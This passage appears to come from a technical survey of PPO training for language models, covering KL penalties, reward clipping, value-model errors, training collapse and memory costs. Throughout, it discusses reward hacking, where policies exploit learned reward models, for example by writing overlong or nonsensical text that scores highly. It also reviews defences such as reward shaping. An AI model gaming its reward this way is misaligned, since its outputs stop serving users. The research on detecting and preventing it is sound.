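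Many programs use the end-of-answer token as padding to bring short answers up to the length of the longest one in a batch. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so it ignores every copy of that token. The model therefore never learns to end an answer, and its summaries often run on. On a plot of answer length, this could be mistaken for the effect of a reward model that overrates long answers.

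### Settings that change how far the policy goes

Once the code works, some of the remaining settings determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, and so how much opportunity it has to exploit the reward. Others determine whether an update improves the objective without damaging the policy, and a few do both.

The KL coefficient β mainly controls how far the policy moves from the original. When Zheng and colleagues varied it, each reduction in the penalty gave both higher reward and a larger departure from the original policy. They call the penalty critical for long runs. With β at 0.05, the curves corrected themselves late in training, whereas runs that relied on reward clipping alone kept drifting. They note that Anthropic had used a weight of only 0.001 and seen no significant effect. The two findings are compatible if the reward scales were similar, because the penalty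 for moving 50 nats is only 0.05 points at 0.001, compared with 2.5 points at 0.05.

Reward clipping limits the distance in another way, by removing the incentive to seek extreme scores. The code first subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, and then cuts off everything beyond a threshold δ:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

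Suppose rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Normalization turns a good answer's score of 3 into 1 and an exploit's score of 9 into 4. Clipping at δ = 0.3 then reduces both to 0.3, so the policy gains nothing by switching to the exploit. But every answer that originally scored above 1.6 is also clipped to 0.3, so training no longer favors excellent answers over good ones.

Zheng and colleagues' policies changed more and reached higher rewards in the second half of training when the threshold δ was looser. Higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers, so the best δ is hard to find in a few trials. Even at δ = 0.3, the warning statistics kept rising slowly, and Zheng and colleagues expected the policy to overoptimize if training continued. They recommend combining a loose threshold with another restraint on the policy.

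Huang and colleagues tested a milder form of rescaling, which divides the rewards by their spread without clipping them. The resulting summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, those trained with and without rescaling did about equally well. Most of the difference in overall win rate came from length, so anyone tuning by that rate alone would have concluded that rescaling makes summaries worse.

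### Settings that decide whether an update is sound

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe their failed PPO runs in detail in an appendix to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They were studying how RLHF makes a model forget other skills, and first had to get PPO working on OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model. Runs kept failing even with supervised fine-tuning beforehand and a KL penalty. The policy would suddenly start refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence, and it did not recover.

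The researchers watched for shorter average answers, unfinished sentences and a sudden drop in reward, which are signs that training has collapsed. The drop in reward distinguishes collapse from overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising. The value model's loss also jumped before or during each collapse.

Lin and colleagues then ran a grid search, testing combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes over each batch, and β. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance between learning and stability, and two passes worked best. Batches of 128 and of 2,048 both led to unstable training, so they settled on 512. Small batches give noisy updates, but Lin and colleagues do not explain why the large ones failed. A batch of 128 can be enough, since Zheng and colleagues sampled that many answers per batch and kept training stable, though they used half the learning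 rate and other safeguards.

The results for β come from more than 20 runs. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as the theory of the optimal policy predicts. Below 0.05, the theory predicts a still higher reward, but the policy collapsed before reaching it and ended up worse than at 0.05. In this setup, raising β to 0.05 therefore prevented collapse, and raising it further limited how far the policy moved from the reference model. The threshold is not general, since OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a β of 0.02.

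Lin and colleagues also suggest that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, may reach a higher reward than full training. Although LoRA can change the network less, a LoRA run may last long enough for the model to learn more.

They ran the final settings with three random seeds and kept the best model, so the results do not show how often those settings fail. They also compared settings by reward and stability, which can identify settings that avoid collapse but does not protect against reward hacking. Among the settings that avoid collapse, this kind of search will tend to favour those that change the policy most, because exploits also raise the reward.

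The learning rate matters even when a program can check the answers. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, PPO improved slowly and steadily. A larger rate raised accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems faster and further, but accuracy fluctuated more and the policy became less exploratory much earlier. The runs used no learned reward model, so errors in one cannot explain the fluctuations. Even with the fluctuations, the larger rate was not a bad choice, at least over the length of these runs.

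The most sensitive setting in these studies was the cap on the entropy bonus, an optional term that rewards the policy for being less predictable so that it keeps exploring. The bonus is subtracted from the loss, so training can lower the loss by making the bonus as large as possible. Zheng and colleagues therefore had to cap it, and a 10% change in the cap was enough to make a run fail. In Lian's runs, the bonus increased the KL divergence and the share of clipped tokens, and accuracy was lower throughout. Even with a cap that worked, Zheng and colleagues saw no clear advantage over a KL penalty, so leaving out the bonus is an easy way to avoid one of PPO's worst sensitivities.

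### Why ratio clipping suits large vocabularies badly

Zheng and colleagues found that changing the clip range ε had little effect, even though it should be the main setting for keeping updates sound, and no value gave the lasting stability of a KL penalty. One likely reason is that they took only a few small steps on each batch, so most probability ratios would have stayed close to 1.

Another variant replaced the previous policy in the ratio with the reference model, so the clip limited total drift from that model. Training fluctuated only in its later stages. Combined with a KL penalty, this variant was more stable than the penalty alone, but the final policy was worse.

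Qi and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in what PPO clips. An update is risky when it moves a lot of probability from some tokens to others. Total variation measures the share that has moved, and it is closely related to PPO's ratio:

$$D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_v\big|\pi(v)-\pi_{\text{old}}(v)\big|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(v)-1|\,\big]$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_old(v) gives the second form. The ratio's average distance from 1, over tokens sampled from π_old, is therefore exactly twice the total variation. PPO limits only the sampled token's ratio, whose distance from 1 can be far from that average.

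In the earlier example, the common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. If all the other tokens grow in proportion, their total probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20. In 99 samples out of 100, the policy draws the common token, whose ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual range. In the remaining sample, it draws one of the others, with a ratio of 20. The average distance from 1 is 0.99 × 0.192 + 0.01 × 19 = 0.38, and half of that is the correct total variation, 0.19. But PPO's limit takes effect only in the one sample out of 100 that draws another token.

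Rare tokens have the opposite problem. The table shows how far a token's probability can move in one round, with ε = 0.2, before clipping removes the incentive to move it further.

| Probability at sampling | Range inside the clip | Largest shift in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 to 1 | 0.198 |

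The same clip range allows the most common token to shift about 10,000 times as much probability as the rarest one. A useful token held to the clip limit would take 38 rounds to rise from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.1, even if the policy sampled it in every round. This matters for reasoning because the words a model uses to change direction often start out rare. Clipping should also slow the spread of a rare exploit, so loosening it has a drawback when the reward is flawed.

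Qi and colleagues replace PPO's ratio test with a limit on total variation. Their simplest version estimates total variation from the change in the sampled token's probability. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a change of about 0.01, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 0.19. A limit of 0.1, for example, would allow the rise and block the fall, whereas PPO with ε = 0.2 blocks the rise and allows the fall.

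They also derive how much a policy's actual improvement can fall short of what the update predicts. The shortfall is at most

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms, T is the maximum answer length and D is the largest total variation at any position. For the same D, going from 53-token summaries to 1,024-token answers raises this limit about 380 times. This is a worst case, and real runs tolerate much larger changes than it would permit. Still, it gives one reason to doubt that settings tuned on short answers will suit long ones.

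To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. Methods with no limit on the updates collapsed even at the very low learning rates usual for language models, while the versions that limited total variation came close to 100%.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would keep an unlimited method from collapsing. It was enough to block updates in which a token had a negative advantage and had already lost more than 0.5 of probability. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, the collapse returned. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the 0.5 threshold. These few updates caused the collapse in this setting, which may be why it is so hard to predict from averages such as the training loss.

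Part of the instability came from the software. Large training systems usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that the limit worked when they measured change from the generating program's probabilities, but a method that had been stable collapsed when they measured from probabilities recomputed by the training program. Many open-source systems use the recomputed probabilities.

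Removing the clipping limits for rare tokens, those with a probability below 0.1, also raised the training reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model considerably faster than ordinary clipping did. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the lower limit raised the reward fastest at first, but the reward later dropped as the policy's outputs became less varied.

Most of these experiments used automatic checks as the reward. In two other runs, which used a learned reward model, the total-variation method again raised the reward faster and further than GRPO. That could just mean it exploited the reward model faster, but one of the resulting models also won 80.9% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, so at least some of the gain extended beyond the reward model. These results are evidence about PPO's clipping, but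 because none of the methods compared had a value model, they don't show how much a better clipping rule would help the full algorithm.

### Removing the reference penalty

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether a tighter clip could prevent reward hacking by making each update smaller. Their experiments combined RLOO's advantages with PPO-style clipping. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, policies overoptimized once a bonus for less predictable answers replaced the KL penalty, while runs with the penalty stayed stable.

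Reducing the clip range to as little as 10⁻⁴ did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter policy from overoptimizing. Even the tightest clip does not restrict the first step on each batch, and those steps add up over a long run. If clipping were a hard limit, a token's probability could grow by only 0.01% per round at that setting and would need almost 7,000 rounds to double.

The two objectives score odd text very differently. Suppose the current policy gives two 50-token answers a log-probability of −100 each. The reference model also gives the first answer −100, but it gives the second, which is strange, −300. Çağatan and Akgün divide the bonus by answer length, so at a coefficient of 0.05 it is 0.1 points for both answers. The KL penalty at β = 0.05 is zero for the first and 10 points for the second. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and the bonus has no comparable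 effect.

Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between successive policies. In runs with the reference penalty, it stayed bounded even when β was so low that the policy eventually overoptimized. In runs with the bonus, it kept growing, even in some runs that looked healthy early on. They conclude that the problem lies in the objective rather than in PPO's update. Since only the objective had changed, growing updates are also poor evidence of a fault in the optimizer.

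A further test flipped the sign of the bonus, so that training rewarded predictable answers. With a coefficient of 10⁻⁶, the 1-billion-parameter policy stopped overoptimizing and reached competitive win rates. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy did not improve stably with any coefficient tested. Small coefficients stalled its learning and larger ones brought back overoptimization, so the bonus cannot be the whole explanation at that size.

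Çağatan and Akgün describe their explanation as correlational. They ran more than 40 configurations, each with a single seed. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy was less stable than both the smaller and the larger one, and the only explanation they offer is possible chance variation. Because they used RLOO, which has no value model, the results also cannot rule out PPO's value model as a cause. Still, the results are good evidence that a smaller ε is no substitute for a penalty tied to the reference model.

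### Recipes that need little searching

PPO's reputation for sensitivity comes largely from people who were searching for settings that work. Starting from a complete recipe may be much easier.

Zheng and colleagues combined the choices that worked best for them into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips the rewards using their past mean and spread, adds a KL penalty, trains the value model before the policy starts to change, reuses only recent rollouts and mixes in ordinary pretraining text. It also caps the gradient and clips the value model's loss. They warn against assuming that more safeguards will help. In their tests, modifying the advantages and the value model's loss together caused conflicts, although each was harmless in some other combination.

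The PPO-max code normalises rewards before it adds the KL penalty, which makes β easier to reuse across reward models. β then sets how many standard deviations of reward are subtracted per nat of KL divergence. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.05 after normalisation acts like 0.1 on the original scores, apart from the effect of clipping. If another reward model's scores spread more widely, the same β acts like a proportionally larger penalty on that model's original scores.

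PPO-max trained stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmlessness, human judges preferred its answers to the SFT model's in 62% of comparisons and preferred the SFT model's in 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These results show that the recipe works, but not how much its additions contributed, because the human evaluation did not include ordinary PPO. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they prioritized stability over final performance.

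Huang and colleagues provide the stronger case for a fixed recipe. They used one learning rate, 3×10⁻⁶, for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, whereas OpenAI's original project had searched for settings separately at each stage. They trained with four random seeds and reported the failures. Without such a search, the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies did better than a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 judged the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries better than human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO also beat the supervised fine-tuned model among summaries of similar length, so longer summaries were not the only reason for the gain.

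The overoptimized runs that Huang and colleagues highlight used 1-billion-parameter models, the size at which the reward models agreed least with GPT-3.5. All three model sizes used the same settings, so the settings alone cannot explain the difference. Weaker reward models are a plausible cause, but the smaller policies may also have contributed.

The recipe has also worked for another team. Çağatan and Akgün adopted it with RLOO as the algorithm, and their runs with a reference penalty were stable at 10⁻⁶. They had also hoped to use Anthropic's dialogue data, but kept to summaries because even DPO failed to beat the SFT model on the dialogues and its results varied widely between runs. Huang and colleagues took nearly every PPO setting except the learning rate from the original OpenAI project, which had already done the search. Their result shows that good settings can be reproducible on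 the task they came from, with summaries of at most 53 tokens, but not how much searching a new task would need.

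## The value model as a source of instability

On a 53-token summary, the value model's task is fairly easy because the final score is at most 53 tokens away. A mathematics solution can run to thousands of tokens, and at each one the value model has to predict the final score of the whole answer.

### Why half-written answers are hard to score

The correct value of a half-written answer is the average score the current policy would get if it finished that answer many times, though training samples only one ending. If the policy would go on to solve the problem 60% of the time, and a correct solution earns 1, the value model should predict 0.6, but its target is 1 in some rollouts and 0 in others. When λ is 1, every token of an answer also has the same target, whether it comes before or after a decisive mistake. The correct values change during training because the policy keeps changing.

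Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated the correct values directly by stopping answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 19 points and having the policy finish each fragment 128 to 256 times. The success rate often jumped from one point to the next, but the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

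Part of the reason lies in the loss. For one answer, it is the average squared gap between the predictions v_t and the final reward R. If v̄ is the average prediction, this loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss}=(\bar v-R)^2+\mathrm{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The second term penalises any variation within the answer. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, and the answer is correct. Accurate predictions have a loss of 0.34 on this answer, while a flat prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Averaged over enough answers, the loss would still be lowest for accurate predictions. But a training run includes few endings for any one fragment, and a flat prediction is easy to learn.

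Li and colleagues also blame repetition. Neighbouring fragments differ by one token, so training on all of them produces thousands of nearly identical updates. They therefore trained the value model at only three points in each answer (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), or four in long answers, where they added one near the end. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Three randomly placed points gave the smaller model only 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points in a long answer are usually far apart too, so neither explanation accounts for why the fixed points worked better.

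### How an error spreads

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, connect the value model's errors to reward hacking. They argue that these errors have no upper limit because a learned reward model's scores have none.

Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt score about 3, but the value model predicts 1.5. At λ = 1, every token in an ordinary answer gets an advantage of 1.5 when it should get about 0, and the update raises the probability of whatever the policy happened to write. These errors cancel out over many samples but not within a single batch, so the policy moves further than the evidence justifies.

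Some of the policy's new answers may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model might score one of them 12. If the value model predicted 3, its error is now 9 instead of 1.5, and with a squared loss the gradient from this answer is six times as large. The same weights determine the value model's predictions for ordinary answers, so the next round's advantages are even less accurate.

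The cycle can also start with the policy. A policy that has found an exploit produces the extreme scores that make the value model's predictions inaccurate, so reward hacking can lead to collapse. Lin and colleagues saw the value model's loss jump before or during each collapse in their experiments, which is consistent with the cycle starting in either the policy or the value model.

Fu and colleagues hypothesize a link between large rewards and poor value learning. Their plots show a smaller and steadier value loss when rewards are bounded, but they did not test each step of the cycle separately. PPO's safeguards also weaken this cycle. The paper's code rescales the advantages within each batch, so one extreme score cannot enlarge the whole update, although it can shrink the credit that other answers receive.

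### Squashing the reward

Their remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), leaves the reward model alone and transforms its score. For each prompt, the reference model writes M answers, and the reward for the policy's answer becomes

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

The reward is the sigmoid of the policy's score minus a reference answer's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the policy's answer would beat the reference. Training starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. Going from a tie to a 2-point lead adds 0.38 to the reward, but going from a 4-point lead to an 8-point lead adds only 0.018, so an exploit with an enormous score receives almost no more reward than a good answer.

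Fu and colleagues also prove a bound on the variance of the return, which is the value model's target. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the discounted return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t]\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound is one million at the paper's γ of 0.999 and infinite at the usual γ of 1, so it is too loose to explain the steadier training. The reward's range gives a much tighter bound, since a final reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

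They tested the idea on Gemma2-2B with about 33,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. In preliminary runs, capping the reward reduced reward hacking, and lower caps reduced it more. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward while improving the win rate against the SFT model.

They then compared PAR with seven other defences after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. The win rates below are against the SFT model and adjusted for length.

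| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Reward standardised by its running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Reward clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
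| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The clipped reward was also bounded, but it failed completely. Its limits followed the running average, so the range that earned extra reward rose with the policy's scores. PAR compares every answer with the fixed reference model and keeps its limits constant.

The outputs of plain PPO explain its win rate of 0.1%. When asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy wrote that one should "fuse captivating cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm", stringing together words that the reward model presumably scores highly. In a run on another dataset, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas. The policy's answer was fluent and on topic but useless, because it praised the beaches, snorkelling and spas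 at length without comparing the prices.

The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% depends heavily on when training stopped, because plain PPO's win rate fell during the run and the table shows it at the end. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for much longer, including during a second pass through the data, when the two closest competitors declined. PAR's training reward also levels off within that period, which helps in deciding when to stop.

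This experiment is weaker evidence about the value model than the theory behind it suggests. Plain PPO's proxy reward kept rising while its win rate fell, so the run overoptimized and did not collapse. PAR also changes which policy is best. At the paper's β of 0.005, increasing the lead from 4 to 8 offsets the penalty for up to 800 nats of KL divergence with the raw score, but only 3.5 nats with PAR. The ceilings and the larger β change the objective in the same direction, and any of these changes could reduce reward hacking even with a perfect value model. The paper's later comparison of four algorithms is better evidence for the value model's role, because shaping helped GRPO, which has no value model, less than it helped PPO.

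### Long answers with a reliable reward

Long reasoning offers a cleaner test because a program can check the final answer, without a learned reward model. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. With PPO's usual settings, the answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward did not depend on length, so the team looked at the advantages and found that they were larger for tokens earlier in the answer.

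Yuan and colleagues traced this to the habit of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give incomplete ones low scores. When it is used as a value model, its predictions rise as the answer gets longer, so every token appears to improve the answer. If this bias raises the prediction by 0.001 per token, then at λ = 0.95 it adds 0.02 to the advantage of a token with a long text after it, but only 0.001 to that of a token at the end. They conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and stops reasoning at length.

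A second problem keeps the value model from correcting its errors. Its usual training target is its old prediction plus the advantage. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³ in the target for a token 1,000 places earlier, so early in a long answer the value model learns almost entirely from its own previous predictions.

The first remedy is value pretraining, in which a frozen policy generates answers and the value model trains on their actual outcomes until its loss settles. The second is to set λ to 1 for the value model's target and to about 0.95 for the policy's advantages. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, plain PPO scored 5.6%. Adding both remedies raised this to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With twice the context length, PPO with both remedies scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

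With the same reward and basic algorithm, PPO either failed or produced a strong result, depending on how the team trained the value model. This is much better evidence of an optimizer fault than any run with a learned reward.

The separate contributions are less clear. Yuan and colleagues report 29.4% both without separate λs and with λ = 1 for the policy. Two other scores also match, so the run without separate λs probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the value model. If so, the further gain to 41.9% came from less noisy policy updates, and the comparison does not measure how much the fading reward damaged the value model.

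### VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, took the same approach further at ByteDance. They noticed that no single λ suits both a short answer and a long one, so they made the policy's λ depend on the answer's length l:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l},\qquad \alpha=0.05$$

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. GAE's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − λ) tokens, so each token's advantage now covers roughly the next 5% of the answer, whatever its length. The final reward still has almost no direct weight (about e⁻²⁰) in the first token's advantage. VAPO therefore continues to rely on the value model's intermediate predictions, which is workable because pretraining and outcome-based targets have improved them.

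VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, against 5 for plain PPO and 50 for DAPO, a leading method without a value model. Its score fell to 11 without value pretraining, 33 without the separate λs, and 45 without the length adjustment. Removing any one of the other four changes, such as the higher upper clip limit or the extra imitation of correct answers, had less effect, with scores of 46 to 55. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61 and none crashed, which is unusually good evidence of reliability for a method with this many parts.

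Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, got good results with far fewer changes. They dropped the KL penalty and set λ and γ to 1. With λ = 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated. They also started the value model from the pretrained language model with a random output layer, which avoids the reward model's bias against unfinished text. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 for DeepSeek's comparable model, which used GRPO and about ten times as many training steps.

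This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who found λ = 1 much worse than 0.95 for the policy. Batch size may explain the difference. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate how closely an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here B is the number of answers per update, ν measures noise, and c is the best alignment possible at any batch size. Relying on an imperfect value model lowers both ν and c. With invented values of c = 0.7 and ν = 500, the alignment is 0.32 for a batch of 128 answers and 0.68 for 8,192. A noisier method without bias, with c = 1 and ν = 4,000, does worse at 128 answers (0.18) but better at 8,192 (0.82), because larger batches average out noise but not bias. Hu and colleagues used 8,192 answers for each policy update.

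Wei and colleagues found this pattern across more than 1,200 training runs, most on simulated control tasks. A value model generally helped with small batches, but its advantage shrank or reversed as batches grew. In control tasks, the noise also increased with the number of steps before the reward, so longer tasks needed larger batches before a method without a value model could catch up.

Value errors do not bias the update at λ = 1, the setting used in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, so that paper shows that PPO can work well when it depends little on the value model. VAPO shows that PPO can also work when it depends heavily on the value model, if that model is trained carefully enough.

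### Repairs since 2025

Most teams chose the simpler option of training without a value model. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes such methods as the default for language models, partly because a full-sized value model doubles the memory requirement. But rollouts take a lot of compute when agents work for dozens of steps, which has revived interest in learning more from each one.

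Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, repaired PPO one part at a time, using the same 1,460 solvable problems on which the total-variation limit was tested. Ordinary PPO collapsed even at λ = 1, and replacing the ratio clip with that limit prevented the collapse, so the value model was not the only source of instability. Training became unstable again when they lowered λ to 0.99, which allowed value errors to bias the policy's updates.

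The value model had been predicting rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Forcing its predictions into that range restored stability, and training it on actual outcomes helped further. Before it was trained on actual outcomes, explained variance, a standard diagnostic that measures the share of variation in the target that the predictions account for, was close to 1 even while the policy was unstable, because the target contained the value model's own earlier predictions. Explained variance is a more reliable diagnostic when it is computed against actual outcomes.

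Qi and colleagues also stopped rescaling advantages within each batch. Most advantages should be close to zero near the end of training, so dividing them by their small spread turns leftover noise into large updates. On a set of about 40,300 problems, their final method did better than a GRPO variant. Both sampled the same total number of answers, but their method sampled one per prompt instead of 16.

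Other recent work also focuses on the value model. *T1* (2026), a project on agents that use a computer terminal, makes a full practice pass over a set of tasks, keeps only the value model, and then begins the real training with λ = 1. *EasyPPO* (2026) attributes instability to how overlong answers are handled and to returns that are much noisier in some cases than in others. Its remedies include dropping overlong answers from the policy's updates but not from the value model's, and adjusting the value loss for the noise.

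### Better value models and flawed rewards

Nearly all of these repairs use rewards from automatic checks. Such rewards are much harder to exploit than a learned one, but a checker can still accept a right answer with bad reasoning. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say their simple check leaves no room for reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0 for a similar reason. Results with these rewards don't show how the repaired value models would respond to a reward that overrates length or flattery.

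In principle, a more accurate value model should make reward hacking worse, or at least make it happen sooner. If the reward model overrates long answers, a more accurate value model gives the policy a less noisy signal to write them. When λ is below 1, the value model also passes credit for an exploit back to the tokens that led up to it.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues comes close to showing this. They gave the value model, but not the policy, the correct answer to each problem. The value model's predictions improved and training reward rose faster. Accuracy on new problems also rose faster at first, but later declined. The reward was correct, and the decline came from overfitting to 1,460 problems. Still, training reward kept improving after accuracy had started to fall, and accuracy peaked earlier with the better value model.

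In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) report the opposite with a learned reward. When they trained dialogue assistants against a noisy reward model, answers grew much longer and performance collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. They then restricted the value model by making it compress its input before predicting and by adding losses that tied it to ordinary language modelling. Average answer length barely changed, from 94 to 95, and task completion rose from 72.1% to 75.9%, with GPT-4o playing the user and judging the result.

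Zhu and colleagues conclude that a strong value model reduces reward hacking, but theirs is strong in an unusual sense, because its design keeps it from fitting every detail of the reward. A value model that doesn't capture the reward's bias toward longer responses may pass less of that bias on to the policy when λ is below 1. It may also simply slow the policy's learning, so that the run ends before overoptimization begins. Comparing task completion at equal proxy reward would help separate these explanations.

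Their experiments with mathematics and science questions also suggest that training can cope with bad rewards without a value model. The training labels came from majority votes, and many were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model's average over four mathematics and three knowledge benchmarks rose from 22.4% to 25.1% with the restricted value model and fell to 20.6% with PPO. A GRPO variant with no value model reached 23.7%.

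The two findings are compatible if accuracy and restraint have different effects. An accurate value model should speed up optimization of whatever the reward measures, while a restrained one may filter out some of the reward's errors. A direct test would train against the same flawed reward with two value models of different accuracy, and score the answers with a gold model. Until someone runs that experiment, a team that improves its value model but keeps a learned reward should expect true quality to peak after fewer steps, and should not reuse the stopping point from its old runs.

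## What PPO costs in memory, time and repeated runs

The value model is hard to train, and it also uses a lot of memory, because a network in training needs about eight times as much as a frozen one.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

In the usual mixed-precision setup with the Adam optimizer, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the two running averages that Adam uses to size its steps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes, for its weight. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that PPO's policy and value model need all of this, while the reference and reward models need only their weights.

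| Network (7 billion parameters each) | PPO | GRPO with a learned reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model | 112 GB | — | — |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 14 GB | — |
| Total | 252 GB | 140 GB | 126 GB |

The totals leave out activations (the intermediate results that an update needs) and the cache of earlier tokens that speeds up generation. Even without counting these, PPO at this size needs at least four 80 GB GPUs, while GRPO and DPO need two.

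The four networks don't have to be the same size. Sheng and colleagues also tested a 13-billion-parameter policy with 70-billion-parameter reward and value models, a combination they expected to produce better answers. By the same arithmetic, this setup needs 1,494 GB of memory, three-quarters of it for the value model.

Sharding splits the data across GPUs. With eight, each would hold 31.5 of the 252 GB, but the total stays the same and the GPUs must keep exchanging pieces. Offloading moves Adam's 12 bytes per parameter to the computer's ordinary memory. This would leave 84 GB on the GPUs, but transfers to and from ordinary memory are slower. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) offloaded Adam's data for every trained network in their benchmarks and used the freed space for larger batches.

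LoRA saves the most memory because it trains only small added matrices. If these have 1% as many parameters as the network, a trained network takes about 15 GB instead of 112 GB. Switching the matrices off turns the policy back into the reference model, so PPO needs no separate copy of that model and would take only about 44 GB in total. Hu and colleagues warn that LoRA can reduce performance, but Lin and colleagues suspected it might help.

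### Why generating answers is slow

*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) reports times for all three training stages of a 13-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs. PPO took 10.8 of the 13.6 hours. Generating the answers was only about 20% of PPO's arithmetic but could take a large share of its time.

A GPU has to read every weight of the policy from its memory to produce one token. For a 7-billion-parameter policy that is 14 GB, which takes 7 milliseconds on a GPU that reads 2,000 GB per second. An answer of 256 tokens therefore takes at least 1.8 seconds, however fast the GPU can calculate. An update is more efficient because it processes all the tokens of a finished answer together. Generating many answers at once is also more efficient, because they share each read of the weights. But each answer needs its own cache, so a GPU with four networks filling most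 of its memory can't generate many at a time.

Hu and colleagues therefore put the four networks on separate GPUs and used vLLM, a program built for fast generation. These are their timings for one pass of PPO over 1,024 prompts:

| Model size (GPUs) | Generating | Scoring | Updating | Copying weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (16) | 56% | 7% | 36% | 1% | 471 s |
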